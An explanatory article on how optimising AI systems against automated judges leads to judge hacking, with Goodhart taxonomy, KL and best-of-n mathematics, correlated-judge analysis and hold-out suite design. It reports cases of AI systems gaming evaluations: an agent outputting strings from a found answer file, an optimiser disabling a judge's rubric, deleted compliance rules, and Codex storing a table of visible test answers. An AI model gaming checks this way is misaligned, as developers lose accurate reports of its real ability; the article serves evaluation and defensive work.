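# Hold-out suites and limits on optimisation when an automated judge does the scoring

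## Why a judge's score stops tracking quality under optimisation

Developers often improve an AI system by changing it until an automated judge gives its work higher scores. The judge may be a reward model (a neural network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer), a general-purpose language model told to grade answers, or a suite of software tests. Every such judge makes mistakes, so a search for high scores finds outputs that the judge overrates as well as outputs that are good. This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Developers have two main defences. They can check quality against evidence kept out of the search, and they can limit how strongly the search optimises the score.

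A system might flag clauses in commercial contracts that break a company's rules and give its reasons. A language-model judge passes or fails those reasons by comparing them with a human reviewer's. A second language model uses the failures to rewrite the system's instructions, and the loop keeps the new version if it does at least as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes running loops of this kind in production. In one case, the pass rate for reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system got no better at finding defective clauses. The pass rate rose because the new instructions made the system phrase every explanation in vocabulary that the judge favoured.

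The optimiser and the judge form a feedback loop, with the optimiser as controller and the judge as sensor. A thermostat works because its heater can change the thermometer's reading only by warming the room. If the thermometer is on the radiator, it reaches the target temperature while the room stays cold. The contract loop had the same fault because the optimiser could raise the judge's score by changing the wording of the explanations, without improving the review. A biased judge used once gives a wrong score, but when its score is the loop's target, the bias steers the optimiser in the wrong direction. Wahi found that repeated optimisation pushes the output towards what the judge wrongly rewards, rather than averaging out the error.

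### Policies, scores and the gap

A policy is the system seen as a probability distribution: π(y|x) is the probability that it gives output y for input x. The base policy, π₀, is the same system before optimisation. The proxy score is the score the judge gives, and true quality is what the judge is meant to measure. A companion paper, Wahi (2026), *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, averages both over the policy's outputs and defines the gap as the difference:

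gap(π) = average proxy score − average true quality

Subtracting true quality from the judge's score requires both to be on the same scale, and even then a large gap can be harmless. A judge that adds two marks to every answer has a gap of two but still ranks the answers perfectly. It is more informative to look at how much the gap has grown since the base policy, alongside the two averages. Developers can't observe true quality directly, so they estimate it using an external referent, meaning evidence that does not come from the judge, such as expert labels or later outcomes. That evidence also has errors.

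Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true quality falls. Judge hacking is a wider term for any gain in proxy score that comes from the judge's errors, whether or not true quality falls.

### How optimisers raise a score

Reinforcement learning changes the policy by updating the model's weights so that outputs the judge scores highly become more probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which a learned value function predicts each score and the update uses the "advantage", roughly the actual score minus the prediction. PPO also clips its updates, so that once an action's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, for instance 20%, changing it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. But the clip compares the new policy with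 the one just before the update, not with the base policy, so many small updates can still move the policy far from it.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does not use a value function. It samples a group of answers to one question and takes its baseline from the group's scores. In the usual form, given in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) keeps PPO's clipping and subtracts a penalty for distance from a fixed reference model. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong but the judge passes one. That answer gets an advantage of roughly 2.5 and the other seven get roughly −0.4, so the update reinforces whatever led the judge to pass it.

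Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one the judge scores highest. This is still optimisation, even though the weights don't change, because the selected outputs follow a different distribution from the model's unaided outputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it using a large reward model in place of human opinion and smaller ones as judges. One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the small judge picked "A sponge". With a hundred, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 against the sponge's 0.23; the large model scored the tornado at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. Results for single prompts are noisy (at 30,000 candidates the winner was a remark about potholes that the large model scored fairly high), and the clean pattern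 appears only in averages over many prompts.

In iterative revision, a model rewrites text in response to the judge's verdicts, either a single answer or the prompt behind all its answers. A scoring trick added to the prompt carries over to every later input rather than staying in one answer. People can at least read a prompt, though Wahi warns that a one-line edit may change behaviour a great deal and a long one hardly at all.

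### KL divergence and the cost of best-of-n

Training steps, candidates and redrafts are different currencies. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence offers a common one by measuring how far the output distribution has moved from the base policy's. For a given input it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

with the sum running over all possible outputs y. The logarithm is natural and the unit is the nat. In words: take the outputs the new policy produces, ask how many times more probable each has become, and average the logarithms. Say the base policy answers yes or no with equal probability and optimisation shifts it to 90% yes. The cost is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161, which is 0.37 nats. Going all the way to 100% yes costs log 2, about 0.69. A policy that starts producing something the base policy could never produce has an infinite KL divergence.

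For best-of-n a short argument gives the cost. Rank the base policy's outputs by proxy score and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single draw lands anywhere in that range with equal probability. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, since the other n − 1 draws must all fall below it. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. The average of log u there is −1/n, so the result is

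log n − (n−1)/n

The KL divergence is therefore 0.64 nats for four candidates, 1.84 for sixteen, and 5.91 for a thousand. It is only about 10 nats even for the 60,000 candidates in the largest run by Gao and colleagues.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had quoted for some years as an equality, is an upper bound. The percentile argument assumes a continuum of outputs in which no two draws are the same, and this assumption fails when there are few possible outputs. If the base policy picks between two answers at 50/50, the true divergence can never exceed 0.69 nats, however many candidates one draws, but the formula already gives 1.84 at sixteen. The formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. The overstatement is negligible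 for long free text but can be large for verdicts or multiple choice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derived the same bound in a different way and extended it to other measures of divergence.

KL divergence is much better for comparing runs of one optimisation method than for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reaches a far higher KL than best-of-n for comparable gains and damage.

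### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Distance alone does not explain why quality suffers. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms.

The regressional effect is plain selection for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone: height goes with ability, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best player. The arithmetic is worth doing, because it marks out how much harm noise can do by itself. Let X be the true quality of an output and Z the judge's error, independent of each other, both normally distributed with mean zero. The judge reports X + Z. For jointly normal variables, the expected value of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by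 the variance of the one we observe. The covariance of X with X + Z is just Var(X), since Z is independent, so for a proxy score c

E[X | X + Z = c] = c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

When quality and noise have equal variances, the slope of expected quality against score is one half. An output scoring 4 has an expected quality of 2, and an output scoring 6 has an expected quality of 3. The gap between score and expected quality grows from 2 to 3, but expected quality still rises. Because the slope is always positive, this kind of noise can make the score overestimate quality, but it can't make further optimisation lower expected quality. True quality did eventually fall in experiments by Gao and colleagues, who concluded that either the noise was of a different kind or another mechanism was at work.

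The effect of optimising against a judge's score depends heavily on whether the judge's errors are normally distributed. Suppose the judge is exact except that, once in a thousand outputs, it adds 10 points by accident, and true quality has a standard deviation of 1. An output scoring 3 is then almost certainly good, but an output scoring 10 is almost certainly an ordinary one that received the extra points, because true quality almost never reaches 10. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that, in general, the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution. It distinguishes a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. Long-tailed errors favour the strong law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption that errors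 are independent of true quality. This brings the theory closer to real judges, whose errors can depend on the answer, as when a judge scores long answers too highly.

Length also illustrates the extremal effect, in which optimisation pushes outputs into a region where the relationship the judge learned no longer holds. If longer answers were better throughout the judge's training data, the judge learns to favour length, and the optimiser keeps lengthening answers after this stops improving them. Gao and colleagues expected this mechanism to account for most of the fall in quality they saw, but this was their interpretation of the curves, and they did not isolate the mechanism experimentally.

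The causal effect can occur without extreme values. It arises when optimisation changes a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, length predicts quality in the data. Padding an answer makes it longer without adding information, so the correlation breaks.

In the adversarial case, another agent with its own aims breaks the link between score and quality. The usual example is the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to use such strategies and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models. By 2026 Wahi had a transcript in which an agent under evaluation found a file of expected answers, noted that it contained the ground truth, and decided to output the exact string.

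*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objected that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that the regressional case does not feel like what Goodhart was talking about. His original wording was about regularities that collapse under pressure "for control purposes", and nothing collapses in the normal case above. The objection has merit for someone running an optimisation loop, because regressional error mostly calls for discounting the scores, while the adversarial heading covers behaviour that needs quite different remedies.

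### Three failures and their safeguards

A more practical approach is to sort failures by what happens to true quality and to the judge. In overoptimisation, quality rises with the proxy score for a while and then falls. In the contract example, quality stayed flat while the optimiser exploited a flaw in the judge that the base policy could easily reach. The remaining failure is interference, where the system accesses or alters the judge, its answer key or the infrastructure around them. Interference may not look like cheating. In another of Wahi's loops, which tuned a judge of code quality, the optimiser replaced the judge's scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning ratings, and the surrounding software silently recorded every rating as 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the broken prompt.

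Caps on optimisation, such as a KL budget, a maximum n or a limit on rounds, are best suited to overoptimisation because they can end a run while quality is still rising. How much they help depends on which outputs the judge overrates. Wahi gives a toy model with five possible outputs and an average true quality of 0.31 at the start. When the judge overrates two poor outputs that the base policy rarely produces, best-of-n raises true quality to about 0.68 before lowering it towards 0.10, so a well-placed cap preserves the gain. A cap has no gain to preserve when the judge overrates a worthless output that the base policy already produces half the time. Under the best-of-n formula, four candidates are then enough to lower true quality from 0.31 to about 0.05, at a KL divergence of less than 0.64 nats.

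A cap on optimisation does not distinguish between these two situations. That requires a measure of quality independent of the judge, applied to a hold-out suite of cases the optimiser has not worked on. This check detects when quality stays flat as the score rises, as well as when it falls. Somebody still has to repair the judge or discard the run once the check has revealed a problem.

The remedy for interference is to remove the access that allows it. Wahi's agents passed all 47 cases of a contract suite when they could read cached answers, but 68.1% of the cases when they ran in a clean workspace without tools. They would probably have scored 100% on a hold-out suite too if its answers had been in the same directory.

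## Choosing ground truth outside the loop and testing the judge against it

The external reference for testing a judge can be an executable check, expert labels, later real-world outcomes, a larger "gold" model, or a second judge or panel. They differ in cost, delay and coverage, but the most important difference is how many of the judge's mistakes they share, because a reference that makes the same mistakes will confirm a false gain.

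| Referent | Cost per case | Delay | Coverage | Errors in common with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executable check | Very low once written | Seconds | Only what code can decide | Few, though it has bugs of its own |
| Expert labels | High | Days or weeks | Almost any task, but few cases | Some, where polish impresses both |
| Later outcomes | Varies | Months or years | Only decisions that people acted on | Few, though other causes blur the result |
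| Larger "gold" model | Low | Seconds or minutes | Almost any task | Many, especially with similar training data |
| Second judge or panel | Low, multiplied by the number of judges | Seconds or minutes | Almost any task | Many |

### What each referent can get wrong

An executable check is usually the best ground truth when the task allows one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) turned written policies into code that gives an exact verdict, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately degraded versions of that code. The exact version also scored every output, so the gap between the degraded and exact scores was visible at each training step.

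Most checkers are less exact. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes the "silent false positive", in which a checker accepts a wrong output and nothing signals a fault. An optimiser can exploit this without access to the checker's source code, because repeated rewards are enough. Checkers also reject good work. Wahi's compliance suites compared the passage a system flagged with the passage a human reviewer had flagged, and failed the system if the two shared less than half of their combined words. Systems that quoted the operative sentence without the boilerplate often failed, although human readers considered their answers correct.

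Experts can assess qualities that no program can, and they sometimes disagree sharply with the judge. One code base in Wahi's tests allocated memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which crashes the program under sustained load. The human expert gave it 1 out of 5 for robustness, but the judge gave it 4 and praised its naming conventions. But expert time is expensive, so suites that depend on it tend to be small.

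Later outcomes, such as whether a contract led to a dispute, depend least on anyone's opinion. They arrive too late to guide a loop that finishes in an afternoon, and they are incomplete, since a clause that a reviewer struck out can't cause a dispute. They are more useful for auditing the expert labels afterwards.

A gold model can score every output of every run. Gao and colleagues could define theirs as the truth, but in production a gold model can be wrong, like any other judge. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared two gold models from different families. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the measured harm from optimisation depended on which model was treated as the truth.

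*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of models to check medical and scientific answers from policies trained against a weaker or a stronger judge. Training against the stronger judge reduced hacking but did not end it. The study counted credit from the training judge as false only when the whole panel rejected it, so the true rate of hacking may be higher. Errors that the panel shared with the training judge would not appear in the count.

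### Why adding judges helps little

If judges made independent mistakes, averaging their scores would gradually cancel the errors out. Afrin and Shihab's covariance analysis, published in August 2026, deals with judges whose errors are correlated. Suppose there are J judges, each judge's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the averaged error is the sum of J variances and J(J−1) covariances, divided by J²:

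variance of average error = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J−1)/J)

The first term shrinks as the panel grows, but the second approaches ρσ² and stays there. Dividing σ² by the whole expression gives the effective number of judges, meaning the number of independent judges that would do equally well:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J−1)ρ)

When the correlation ρ between judges is positive, a panel is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, a panel of a thousand judges is equivalent to slightly less than two independent ones.

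Measured correlations between judges are high enough that a panel is worth far fewer independent votes than it has members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026), which studied automatic labelling in e-commerce, measured correlations of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. Its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes. Mixing families helps, but at a correlation of 0.34 even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than three votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 votes, and shared errors persisted across changes of model family, prompt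 style and training seed.

The remaining error does more harm under optimisation. For best-of-n with K candidates, Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected overstatement of the winner's quality is at most √(2v log K), plus any constant offset in the scores. Here v is the variance of the error averaged across the judges, and the bound requires error tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Their panel of four judges from three model families was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. The bound for this panel on 32 candidates is therefore the same as for one judge on ten. Four independent judges would have lowered it to the bound for one judge on two or three candidates.

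Averaging judges' scores still helps somewhat. On maths problems, using the average of five judges' scores picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge, and none of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat a plain mean. The model producing the answers solved only 3% of the problems, which limited how much benefit any method could show.

Disagreement among judges reveals only the errors that differ between them. If every judge gives an answer 8, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and every judge may be overrating it. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can tell these cases apart without further assumptions, which is the formal reason for seeking ground truth outside the panel.

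The outside evidence, or referent, has random error of its own, which in this analysis looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Using two referents with independent errors can remove this noise. The evaluator measures the judges' errors against each referent and takes the covariance between the two sets of measurements. Independent errors are more plausible for an exact checker and a held-out judge than for two closely related language models.

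In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) measured how a shared error affects a trained model. They used reinforcement learning to teach models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". One judge, set to accept only the 35% of answers it rated most likely to be correct, rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The Llama model trained on its verdicts then refused to answer 98% of the new questions about such capitals that it had previously answered correctly. A majority vote of five equally strict judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two models trained on it refused to answer 85% and 95% of such questions.

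A judge that could see the reference answers caused no such loss. The loss didn't show in the overall accuracy and abstention rates, which were about the same as under an equally strict grader that rejected answers at random. Ground truth from outside the loop can reveal a failure like this only if someone breaks the results down by type of question.

### When the labels are wrong

Expert labels can be wrong by the time they reach the loop. The evidence here comes from Wahi's September 2026 field report, which covers ten evaluation suites of 9 to 100 cases each. It is one author's account of systems that outsiders cannot inspect. The systems all use one model family, and most of the figures come from single runs. The report is therefore good evidence that these failures occur, but not reliable evidence of how often.

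The contract labels came from working reviewers, who recorded whether each clause broke the rules, which words were at fault and why. The software that converted these records into labels looked for a particular string in the metadata. When the string was missing, it marked the clause as compliant, even if the reviewer's comment said the opposite. As a result, one agreement that lacked compulsory tax clauses entered the suite as compliant. The system correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted a false alarm. To stop the alarm, the optimiser deleted the tax-compliance rules from the system's instructions, which improved the score but made the system worse at its job.

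A hold-out suite's labels would have contained the same error if they had passed through that software. Comparing a sample of labels with the reviewers' comments would probably have exposed the error before optimisation began.

The code-quality suite had a different weakness. Senior engineers scored 15 directories of source code and settled disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores came within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to label the other 39. A judge tuned on a 15-directory subset reached 80% exact agreement with the reference scores on that subset, but only 51.9% on all 54 directories.

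Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, which is plausible, but the 80% agreement comes from only 15 directories. That means 12 matches, and the usual 95% interval for 12 out of 15 runs from about 55% to 93%. The 51.9% figure also measures something different from agreement with engineers, because a model supplied most of the labels. We don't know how often the judge would agree with engineers on the other 39 directories.

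Rewriting the judge's instructions had not helped. Agreement stayed between 42.6% and 46.3% over four rounds of tighter definitions, new rules and verification steps. It reached 51.9% only when Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score. That was five more matching directories than in the previous round and three more than with the original instructions.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

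These production cases have no control group. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) reports a controlled experiment on what happens when reinforcement learning optimises against a fallible judge. Wang used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Each judge was a language model that saw the problem and the proposed solution but never the reference answer. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

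Wang used eight judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and tested 12 policy–judge pairings, or cells, with two to four random seeds each. Training had no KL penalty. Every few steps, Wang tested the policy on 200 held-out problems and used a program to compare its answers with the reference answers.

The judges accepted more of the held-out answers as training went on, but the answers did not improve. With the 0.5B policy and a 3B judge, acceptance rose from 0.57 to 0.91 over 150 steps while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. Averaged over seeds, no cell gained more than 0.04 in accuracy at any point. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent, ordinary-looking solutions. A 7B judge accepted one in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

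To test whether this training recipe could raise accuracy under any reward, Wang repeated it with the reference answers as the reward. On 500 held-out problems, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judges' rewards had prevented this policy from improving. The smaller policy's accuracy rose by 0.022 (−0.015 to 0.059), which is not a detectable gain, so its failure to improve under the judges can't be blamed on them. The judges do seem responsible for the steep falls, because the smaller policy's accuracy on the original 200 problems ended at 0.32 with the reference answers as the reward and at 0.02 under the smallest OLMo judge.

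Wang measured each judge's starting ability by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Wang also set an acceptance threshold for each cell at which the judge accepted 80% of the correct answers at the start, and then tracked the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers above that threshold. The "fooled fraction" is the rise in this rate as a share of the largest rise possible:

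h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR₀ is the false positive rate before training. The 3B judge at first accepted 26.5% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers and later accepted 86%, so h was about 0.8. The onset of hacking is the first step at which h reaches a chosen level (0.3 or 0.5) for two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is the average h over steps 101 to 150. The table gives the results for the 0.5B policy.

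| Judge | AUC at start | Acceptance, start → step 150 | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.82 |
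| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.37 |

Over all 12 cells, judges with a higher AUC had lower plateaus, with a rank correlation of −0.69 and a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each model family, the larger judge also had a lower plateau. Neither AUC nor size reliably predicts the plateau across families, since the Llama 8B and OLMo 7B judges started with nearly the same AUC but reached plateaus of 0.67 and 0.85.

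Wang also tested whether hacking starts later when the judge is further ahead of the policy in ability. Two comparisons chosen in advance went against this idea. In one, the 3B judge was further ahead of the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge was of the 1.5B policy, yet hacking began 3.5 times sooner with the first pair, measured at the 0.5 level. At the 0.3 level, the 0.5B policy had moved 5.0 to 7.3 nats from its starting point and the 1.5B policy had moved 13.5 to 15.8 nats, although the second range comes from only two of four runs. A cap of ten nats would have come after hacking began in the 0.5B policy and well before it began in the 1.5B policy.

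Twelve cells are too few to settle whether the judge's AUC or its lead over the policy matters more, especially since Wang calculates the lead from the AUC. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it came from a different model family, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges weaker than the systems they grade. With 200 test problems, the experiment could also have missed gains of a few hundredths. All the results come from one maths task, small models and judges that answered without reasoning first. They may not hold for larger models, judges that reason before giving a verdict, or training with a KL penalty.

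### Sampling sharpening

In Wang's experiment, the accuracy of the policies' answers during training rose in 11 of the 12 cells, in one case from 0.51 to 0.74. The training data alone would have suggested that the policies were learning, but in the cells that Wang checked, most of the increase came from "sampling sharpening".

During training, a model usually samples each word at random according to the probabilities it assigns. In greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable next word. Suppose a model's greedy answer to a question is right, but it gives that answer in only 60% of random samples. Training that shifts more probability to the most likely words might raise this to 95%. Sampled accuracy would go up, although the model would not have learned to solve anything new.

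After 50 steps with the 3B judge, the 1.5B policy had gained 0.23 in sampled accuracy on held-out problems but only 0.035 in greedy accuracy, and the greedy gain could be chance. The 0.5B policy gained 0.13 and 0.004 respectively. Training on the reference answers also raised sampled accuracy much more than greedy accuracy at 50 steps, so this sharpening is not itself a sign of judge hacking. It is useful if users will receive random samples, but it is weak evidence that the judge's feedback has taught the policy anything. Measuring greedy accuracy on held-out problems before and after training helps to distinguish sharpening from learning.

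In a related result, Yue and Vance found that models trained with an answer key were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained models, which sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained where the samples disagreed most.

### What to measure before a run

Developers often report a judge's average agreement with ground truth, but this can hide a high false-positive rate. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge accepts all 80 plus 10 of the 20 wrong ones, it has 90% agreement but a 50% false-positive rate. An optimiser can exploit those false positives however well the judge handles correct answers.

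*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared two judges of maths answers in runs with the same starting policies. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge (0.979 accuracy) in all three runs and the less accurate one (0.933) in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

The most useful measurement before a run is therefore the judge's false-positive rate on the policy's own outputs. Developers can sample answers from the base policy on the tasks it will train on, use the external referent to find the wrong ones, and count how many of these the judge accepts. The sample should include hard problems, since Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on those. It also has to be fairly large. If the judge accepts none of 300 independently drawn wrong answers, its false-positive rate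 is probably below about 1%, but accepting none of 30 only suggests a rate below about 10%.

Some flaws are too rare in the base policy's outputs for a sample to catch, so it helps to add known tricks to the sample, such as empty answers and stock opening phrases. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training against faulty judges, cites a run in which 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:". How often the policy produces a flaw matters as well as how often the judge accepts it, and Lyu and colleagues combined the two rates to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first.

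The pattern of errors matters too. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) kept the false-positive rate fixed while varying how many problems the same wrong answer would pass on, and found that this could either suppress or amplify hacking. A list of the accepted wrong answers, grouped by type, is therefore more informative than the rate alone.

A low false-acceptance rate can rise during training. The best judge in Wang's experiment accepted 16% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers at first and 47% later, because training changed which wrong answers the policy gave. Developers need to repeat the measurement on fresh outputs during the run. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tracks acceptance and correctness separately, along with the "hacked share", the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong. If accepted answers rise from 50% to 70% of all outputs while answers that are both accepted and correct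 fall from 40% to 35%, the hacked share rises from 20% to 50%.

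## Building a hold-out suite and keeping it out of the agent's reach

A judge's false-positive rate shows how a run could go wrong, but developers need to check the run's results on a hold-out suite to find out whether it did. The suite is useless if a trick that passes the visible cases also passes the hidden ones, or if the agent can access the answers.

### What should differ from the visible cases

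The easiest hold-out suite to build is a random sample of the existing cases, graded by the same judge. Only the inputs differ from those in the visible tests, so the suite catches memorisation. A program that stores the answers to the visible tests will fail on the new inputs, and so will a prompt that relies on the names of the parties in particular contracts.

But new inputs don't catch a shortcut that works on every input. The reason is easier to see after splitting the gap into two parts:

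visible score − true quality = overfitting + grading error

Overfitting here is the visible score minus the hold-out score, and grading error is the hold-out score minus true quality. A trick that fools the judge in both suites raises both scores by the same amount, so overfitting stays at zero and grading error increases by the full false gain. Nobody can observe that error while the same judge grades both suites.

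The shortcut in Wahi's contract loop was of this kind. The new instructions wrapped every explanation in a fixed preamble full of terms the judge rewarded, which raised the pass rate for reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% without improving defect detection.

The preamble did not depend on the clause, so it would have worked just as well on contracts the optimiser had never seen. Wahi's software issues an overfitting warning when the visible pass rate rises and the hold-out pass rate does not. With the same judge scoring both suites, both rates would have risen and the software would have issued no warning. The suites also compared the system's verdict on each clause with the reviewer's, a check that requires no language model and that no preamble can influence. At least part of a hold-out suite therefore needs a different evaluator from the one in the optimisation loop. If expert labels are too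 expensive for every case, experts can grade a random subset.

### New combinations of features: SpecBench

Software tests often check one feature at a time, and a program can pass all of them without working as a whole. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how large this problem is for AI coding agents. The benchmark, released in May 2026, has 30 programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). Each task has a written specification, a visible test suite that the agent can run as often as it likes (59 tests on average), and a hidden test suite (93 tests on average).

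The hidden tests mostly combine features that the visible tests check one at a time. In the database task, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The hidden tests are fair because the specification already requires these combinations and a reference program passes every test in both suites. Subtracting the hidden pass rate from the visible pass rate gives the gap defined earlier, with the hidden tests standing in for true quality.

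All the models came close to a perfect visible score, but their hidden scores differed widely, and weaker models had larger gaps between the two. The gap also grew with task size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length is a loose predictor (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

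The most blatant case came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, when asked to write a C compiler. It produced a program that recognised each visible test and printed a stored answer from a 2,900-line table. This program scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded the real compiler because it selected candidates by their visible scores.

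Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces could not pass information to one another. For this reason, one database program scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects both cheating and ordinary unfinished work. The gap can also be misleadingly small. A program that does nothing fails both suites and has a gap of zero, so the hidden pass rate matters as much as the gap.

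Developers could respond by adding combined tests to the visible suite. Zhao and colleagues tried this, with mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler task, and hardly moved on several others. The database task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement there amounts to about three tests. Combined tests seem to help when the agent could already do the work but had no reason to. Once these tests are visible, the hold-out suite has to differ from the visible suite in some other way.

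A hold-out suite can also cover kinds of input that the visible suite never includes. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its development relied on a standard collection of more than 900 C programs, all of which it handled correctly. On SpecBench it scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones. Nearly all the lost marks came from faulty programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The standard collection contains only valid programs, so nothing in the compiler's development had rewarded it for rejecting faulty ones. About half of the hidden tests (150 of 299) came from that same collection, so they were not held out for this compiler, and 83.3% probably overstates how well it would do on tests that were.

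### Why EvilGenie found less use for hidden tests

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) came to a less favourable view of hold-outs in *EvilGenie*. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests, in a workspace where the agents could read and edit the test files. For each problem they held back a random 30% of the tests, up to ten. They also had language-model judges read the problem and the submitted code and say whether the submission was a hack. People then reviewed every submission that any method had flagged.

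Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were hacks, and three were heuristics, meaning programs that solve the easy inputs and guess on the rest. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual input. Three more heuristics, all from Anthropic's Claude Code, passed both the visible and hidden tests. GPT-5 did better as a judge. On the problems with unambiguous tests, it raised one false alarm and missed no hack that the reviewers knew of. They only spot-checked unflagged submissions, so a hack that every method missed may not have been counted. Still, the hidden tests added little to what the judge found.

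Several differences between the studies could account for this. EvilGenie drew its hidden tests at random from the same set as the visible ones, so a heuristic that worked on the visible tests usually worked on the hidden ones too. SpecBench's hidden tests required something the visible ones didn't. EvilGenie also had few hidden tests per problem. If a heuristic fails on 5% of inputs, ten random tests will expose it only 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), while 93 tests will expose it 99% of the time.

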